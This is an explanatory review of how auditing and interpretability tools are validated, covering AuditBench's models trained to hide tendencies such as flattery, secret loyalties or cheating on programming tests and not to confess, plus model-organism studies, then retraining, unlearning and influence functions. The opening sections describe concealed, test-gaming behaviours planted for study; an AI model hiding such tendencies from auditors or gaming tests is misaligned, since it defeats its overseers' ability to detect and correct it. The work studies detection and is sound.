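Auditors often want to know whether a language model conceals an undesirable tendency. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* to test tools for finding such tendencies. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models were trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The tougher method, KTO, also penalised confessions directly.

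They first checked that the models' outputs showed the behaviours. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, and a language model graded the answers. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had ordinary chat access. At the end, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right. These are some of the overall results:

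| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied texts without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has started | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's activations. Each used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts. Without these prompts, the agent did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often ignored the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it.

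Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with KTO. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

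Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that use only prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well the SAE would work on a new model. On another model, which cheats on programming tests, the SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still failed to work out the behaviour.

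The success rates measure how often the agent finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it raises a false alarm, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and up to nine of the ten guesses in a successful run can be wrong. False alarms do occur. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misconduct they do not engage in, and the agent wasted time following it up. The benchmark also has no record of which parts of each model produce the behaviour, so it cannot show whether the model uses the SAE features that helped the agent.

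### A procedure for testing a metric

A fuller test needs models without the behaviour as well. Its steps are:

1. State the claim that the metric should support, such as "a high score means that this model favours one political party".
2. Build models with the behaviour and comparison models without it. Train the comparison models for as long, and on data that is just as narrow but harmless.
3. Confirm from outputs that the behaviour is present in one group and absent from the other.
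4. Fix a threshold, and have someone who doesn't know which models are which compute the metric.
5. Report both hits and false alarms, along with the results of a simple baseline, such as questioning the model.

In an invented example, a metric flags 18 of 20 models that have the behaviour and 8 of 20 that don't. Its sensitivity, the share of affected models it flags, is 18/20 = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of unaffected models it does not flag, is 12/20 = 0.60.

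Suppose 5% of real models have the behaviour. Among 1,000 models, the metric would flag 45 of the 50 that have it and 380 of the 950 that don't. Only 45 of the 425 flags, or about 11%, would be correct. Now suppose that questioning the models flags 17 of the 20 positives and 3 of the 20 negatives. Questioning misses one more of the 20 positives than the metric does, but if 5% of models have the behaviour, about 23% of its flags would be correct.

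For half of the flags to be correct at 5% prevalence and 0.90 sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 4.7%. Twenty comparison models are too few to establish this, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below about 4.7% would take 62 comparison models with no false alarms.

All of these figures assume that the metric works as well on real models as on the ones built for the test.

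### Traces of narrow training

There is good reason to doubt that assumption. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on a narrow topic. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

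δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

They then converted δ into words, and added an amplified copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". With the amplified δ added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cake baking.

An AI agent with this information and five chances to question the models identified the general aim of the training in 91% of the model organisms. An agent with 50 chances to question them but no access to activations identified it in 39%. The first agent could identify it in 82% without asking any questions.

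Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cake-related words all the time, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along δ with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as one would expect if the bias towards the topic had been harming those predictions.

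Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. The method therefore works on narrow model organisms, but its 91% success rate is little evidence that it would find tendencies that arise during broad training. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces. When unrelated text made up half the mix, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the fine-tuning topic. In some cases, though, the models also learned the false facts less well.

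These results seem to conflict with AuditBench, where tools that used only prompts did best, but the two studies made different comparisons. Minder and colleagues' method needs the original model as a reference, and their agent without access to activations had no second model to write prompts for it. The AuditBench models had also learned not to confess.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

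Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the result depends on how the behaviour was trained in. They built 61 models from two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

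Szablewski and colleagues trained each quirk in seven ways. Six used documents, example conversations or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh, which they consider more realistic, worked the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had originally used. They also made 96 "students" by training clean copies of the other base model on answers from either a model with the quirk or one told to act it out.

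A stronger quirk might be easier to detect, so they adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. With few exceptions, versions trained directly were within 6 percentage points of the seventh. They then applied several interpretability tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator using an oracle identified the quirk:

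| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

A tool could therefore look fairly good or almost useless depending on which models someone tested it on. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves a trace. Because a student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, it may not pick up that style.

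The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks, tools and base models. Changing the source of the training data for the submarine quirk altered the scores, even though the models mentioned submarines equally often. Changing the order of the data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk, which was already hard to detect.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a much more consistent drop. The results may differ because mixing also weakened what some of Minder and colleagues' models learned, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant.

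They recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways, including students, and reporting how strongly each model shows its behaviour. This would reveal whether a tool depends on one training recipe, but not which recipe best resembles the way harmful tendencies arise in real models. Small models with harmless quirks may be a poor guide to how those tendencies arise.

The oracles also got their low scores on activations from prompts that did not trigger the quirk, which limits what the scores show. Suppose a unit is active only when the model is about to recommend Italian food. On a prompt about football, its activation is 0 both before and after training, so no tool could find the quirk in it. The low scores still matter in practice, because an auditor who doesn't know what triggers a behaviour faces the same difficulty. But they don't show that the tools would fail on prompts about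 food. On those prompts the model's answers already reveal the preference, so a tool would have to do better than someone who just reads the answers.

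## What can replace retraining when a model is too large to retrain?

The retraining experiments on class selectivity, syntactic attention and copying used networks with at most a few billion parameters. The first obstacle to repeating them on larger models is the amount of computation required. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 580 days on one processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each extra random seed or control run requires as much computation again, and the largest current models are far bigger.

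The developers of the most capable models usually keep their training data and intermediate checkpoints private. Without the data, outside researchers cannot retrain the same model with one thing changed, even if they have the money. They can instead study the checkpoints of open models, repeat a stage of training that takes less compute, estimate the effect of removing data, or run the experiment on a smaller model.

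### Public checkpoints

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of language models for this kind of research. Its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order, and published the data and checkpoints. The OLMo family also has public checkpoints. Researchers can use these checkpoints to see what develops first. Xun, for example, found that information was readable in Pythia long before the outputs reflected it.

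The order of events during training can refute a claim about learning. If an ability appears before a structure does, the ability did not need that structure to develop. If the structure appears first, the ability may still not depend on it. For example, better word embeddings at step 5,000 could lead to both a new attention pattern at step 10,000 and better grammar at step 12,000, even if the grammar doesn't depend on the attention pattern. Separating these possibilities requires an intervention, which published checkpoints don't include. With open data, anyone who can afford more training can run one. Pythia's developers did this when they changed how often gendered terms appeared in the pretraining data to test the effect on the models' biases.

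Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show a change during training. The released checkpoints for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 1,000 steps apart, missed a period early in training when the model does worse than chance on the indirect object task. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 trained the model again and saved it every 50 steps. Performance on the task in the new run was lowest at step 2,850.

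Some of the published checkpoint files are wrong. Two studies from September 2026 found this problem in Pythia-2.8B. Ravulapalli and Chadha left the model out because its checkpoints had duplicate weights. Xun computed a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every checkpoint, found identical weights at different training steps, and switched to a verified copy.

Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced five generations of these files. In the latest generation of the standard model, two file formats hold the same weights at every step, so a researcher who used them would conclude that nothing changes during training. A third format holds the weights of a sister model trained on data with duplicate documents removed, so its files show a believable course of development for the wrong model. The third format would pass Xun's check, which required the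 hashes to differ from one step to the next. Catching this error requires comparing hashes between models as well.

Li also suspected that the sister model had never been trained on the deduplicated data, and tested this by resuming training from its first checkpoint on each version of the data. Training on the standard data always produced weights closer to the published ones. With 16 processors, the distance was 2.36 for the standard data and 2.63 for the deduplicated data. In a control with the 70-million-parameter model, the deduplicated data gave the closer match, as expected. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". No run reproduced the published weights exactly, and Li had at most 16 processors, while the developers had used 64. A hash could not reveal this problem, because the files are intact and only the description of the data seems to be wrong. Li reports that EleutherAI,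 which developed Pythia, is fixing the corrupt files.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it. They often compare one base model with one fine-tuned version, but this can't separate the effect of the training from chance differences between runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured those chance differences for three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, uses scores for the model's own answers.

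They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to call software functions, and repeated the SFT experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 texts through each model and used SAEs trained on the base model to find which latents in an earlier layer were active together with which latents in a later one. They kept the set E of the 10,000 strongest pairs and defined the distance between two models as

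D = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|.

The distances between runs that differ mainly in their random seed form a noise band. A fine-tuned model falls outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

| Model and training | Between reruns | From the base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
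| Qwen, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Only SFT produced a change clearly larger than the variation between its own runs. In Qwen, SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs, while two SFT runs differed from each other in about 180. The GRPO runs provide a less reliable baseline than the others because they also varied in length and one used a different reward.

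Chen, Le and colleagues treat a result inside the band as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that nothing changed. Their numbers support this caution. If each run replaced entirely different pairs, two runs would differ from each other by twice as many pairs as each differs from the base. The GRPO runs differed from each other about as much as they differed from the base, so about half of their changes must have been the same. For SFT, about 70% of the changes were the same. Some of this overlap may come from pairs near the 10,000 cutoff, which any small disturbance could add or drop.

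The number of reruns limits the p-value, as it does with random-network baselines. With four reruns, the p-value cannot fall below 1/5, however large the effect. Chen, Le and colleagues later ran SFT 20 times, and all 20 runs fell outside the noise band, which gives a p-value of 1/21. When a developer releases only one checkpoint for each stage of training, as with the public Tulu-3 models, outsiders have no noise band.

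A change outside the band does not necessarily mean that the model works differently. When Chen, Le and colleagues interfered with the latents found only in the SFT model's strongest pairs, the model's output changed 12 times as much on average as when they interfered with random latents. But relative to latents specific to the base model, these latents mattered less in the SFT model than in the base model at two of the three settings, the opposite of what one would expect from a new mechanism. The third setting failed a preliminary check. The researchers therefore claim a change in structure but not in mechanism.

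### How quickly removed concepts return

Brief retraining can also test whether an edit to a model lasts. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds.

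| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after the removal and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The share of neurons that responded strongly to place names was highest in the last layer before the removal and in a middle layer after retraining. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before.

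Lo and colleagues think the fast recovery is specific to removing a concept, because DistilGPT2 recovered more slowly from losing random neurons. But losing random neurons did far more damage, so the model had more to recover. The greater damage also casts doubt on whether the ranking found the neurons DistilGPT2 needed most. Because the retraining used the original labelled task, the models may have learned parts of it again from scratch instead of recovering something that was still there.

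Telling these apart requires a comparison model that never learned the removed content. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen content from a trained model, sometimes includes one. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) removed a tenth of a dataset from its models, then trained them on a tenth of what it had removed. It measured whether a model could reproduce the rest of an answer from a short opening. The comparison model, trained without the removed data, stayed poor at this throughout. Some unlearned models sharply regained the ability, while the model unlearned with the best method stayed close to the comparison model.

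Other studies find that removed content comes back. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods brought accuracy on the removed material below 0.4, where guessing would give 0.35. One epoch of training on other, similar material raised accuracy above 0.45, and five epochs raised it to about 0.5. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data containing none of the removed content can bring it back. *SoK* (2025), a review, concludes that current methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it.

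An unlearned model may fail to relearn the removed material because it no longer works well in general. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions that still worked well in general regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the removed material, but versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. The paper also measured how much unlearning had changed the model's internal structure for the removed material, and this metric had a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.030) with the accuracy regained. Brief retraining can therefore help validate a metric computed on frozen models.

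Relearning tests show what a damaged model can recover, but not whether the original model could have learned without the removed parts. Retraining the output weights of the three-unit network has the same limitation.

### Estimating the effect of removing data

An influence function estimates, from a frozen model, how removing one training example would change it. Let θ be the trained weights, N the number of training examples and z the example to remove. The estimated new weights are

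θ₋z ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z would rise as each weight increases. Removing z takes away the pressure to keep that loss low, so the weights drift in this direction. H, the Hessian, is a table describing how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the drift larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the other examples resist less there. The factor 1/N is z's share of the training objective. The estimated effect on the loss for a test example t is

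change in L(t) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that the model would do worse on t without z.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training on 1, 2 and 6 sets θ to their average, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimate of θ without that example is 3 + (1/3)(−3) = 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. In this model, the error becomes tiny with thousands of examples.

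The calculation is harder for neural networks. A model with 160 million weights has a Hessian with about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers approximate it. They also add a small constant, called damping, so that the Hessian can be inverted. The derivation assumes that training reached a unique best set of weights, which is rarely true of a neural network.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the estimates with real retraining by deleting 20 training examples, one at a time. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

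- Retraining begins from the original starting weights, while the estimate begins from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the estimate close to the trained weights.
- Most networks stop training early, so retraining also includes the effect of extra training.
- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- The software solves the equations only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions answer a different question, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF is the set of weights θ′ that minimises

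(average change in predictions on the training data) − (1/N) L(z) + (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where a special distance measures the change in predictions and λ is the damping. In other words, it asks how the trained model would change if someone pushed it to do worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were.

The table shows how well the estimated changes in test loss correlated with the actual changes on MNIST.

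| Network | Retrained from the start | Trained further without z | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are compatible with no relationship. The correlation of −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme values, since the corresponding rank correlation was 0.01. The match with the PBRF is much better, although for LeNet the rank correlation was only 0.52.

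Bae and colleagues point out that the PBRF is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it as the target for large language models. But the PBRF measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, so it cannot show that the model needed the example to learn something.

### Checking the estimates against retrained models

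Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes very little, so researchers now tend to test attribution methods on large random subsets. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw random subsets S₁, S₂ and so on from the training data, each containing, for example, half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example t.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that subset.
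4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, and average it over many test examples.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the third step assumes that the effects of examples add up. This assumption fails when examples duplicate one another. Suppose either of two documents is enough to teach a model a fact. Removing one changes nothing, so each document scores zero when removed alone, but removing both loses the fact. Even the best additive prediction, which counts how many of the two documents are present, has a Pearson correlation of only 0.82 with the result when each document is included independently with 50% probability.

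Chance variation in training lowers the score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relationship for ordinary correlation:

observed score = true score / √(1 + q/n).

Here n is the number of models trained on each subset, and q is the variance between those models divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. The median q was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR10, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT. A perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 on the image classifier with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. On GPT-2, it would score 0.85 with one model per subset. Scores from different models are not directly comparable unless researchers correct for these different maximums.

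Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two models per subset and remove its effect. Their method reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 had without it.

Results for language models vary widely. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports an LDS of 0.11 on Pythia-14M, after a wide search for the best settings. The test used 100 models fine-tuned on random halves of the data. If the noise was similar to GPT-2's and each subset had one model, correcting for the noise would raise the score only to about 0.13. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) reports that its method, AirRep, had the highest LDS on every evaluation dataset among the methods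 compared. AirRep learns to predict the effect of training data from examples of that effect, instead of deriving it from a formula.

Tests of this kind on language models usually retrain only the fine-tuning stage. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), each run that checks a ranking of training texts starts from the pretrained GPT-2. Success in these runs would not show that the method can trace an ability to the pretraining data. Testing that directly would take more computing than the retraining the method is meant to replace. With 100 half-sized subsets and five models for each, it would take as much computing as training the full model 250 times. The paper avoids some of this computing in its LDS test by reusing results that other researchers had published from 100 retrained models.

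### Smaller models as stand-ins

When a model is too large to retrain, researchers have to validate influence estimates on smaller models. They can also use small models to run any of the interventions during training that were used on BERT and induction heads. Both approaches depend on the results carrying over to the larger model.

Results from small models sometimes hold in larger ones. AirRep learned only from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but it predicted the effects of training data on versions with up to 7 billion parameters without being changed. The SFT result held in both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Şahin and colleagues found that models can learn in-context tasks with much weaker copying, and their results were similar at 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models in these comparisons are about 3 to 14 times the size of the smaller ones, and the gap between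 small models and the largest existing ones is greater than that.

Other results have changed with model size. Sabry and Belz's extra copying data increased the number of induction heads in their two smaller models but not in the largest. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two probes on a middle layer of Pythia, one limited to directions that affect the right answer's score and the other to directions that separate the possible answers. At 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, the first probe did worse relative to the second as training went on, with rank correlations of −0.90 and −0.89 between training step and the first probe's lead. The pattern did not replicate at 6.9 billion, where the correlation was 0.36, but they had only seven checkpoints at this size, too few to show a clear reversal.

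A small model may also lack the ability in question. In the same study, probes could not reliably decode which task belonged to which entity in models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but could in those with 1 billion or more, so an experiment on the smallest models would have had no such ability to suppress.

Running the intervention at several model sizes would show whether its effect is stable or changes steadily, though the trend may not hold beyond the largest size tested. The larger model's checkpoints can also be used to test the explanation. If suppressing a structure prevents an ability in small models, the ability should not appear before that structure in the larger model. If it does, the explanation does not carry over. Finding that the structure appears first is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it for the larger model.
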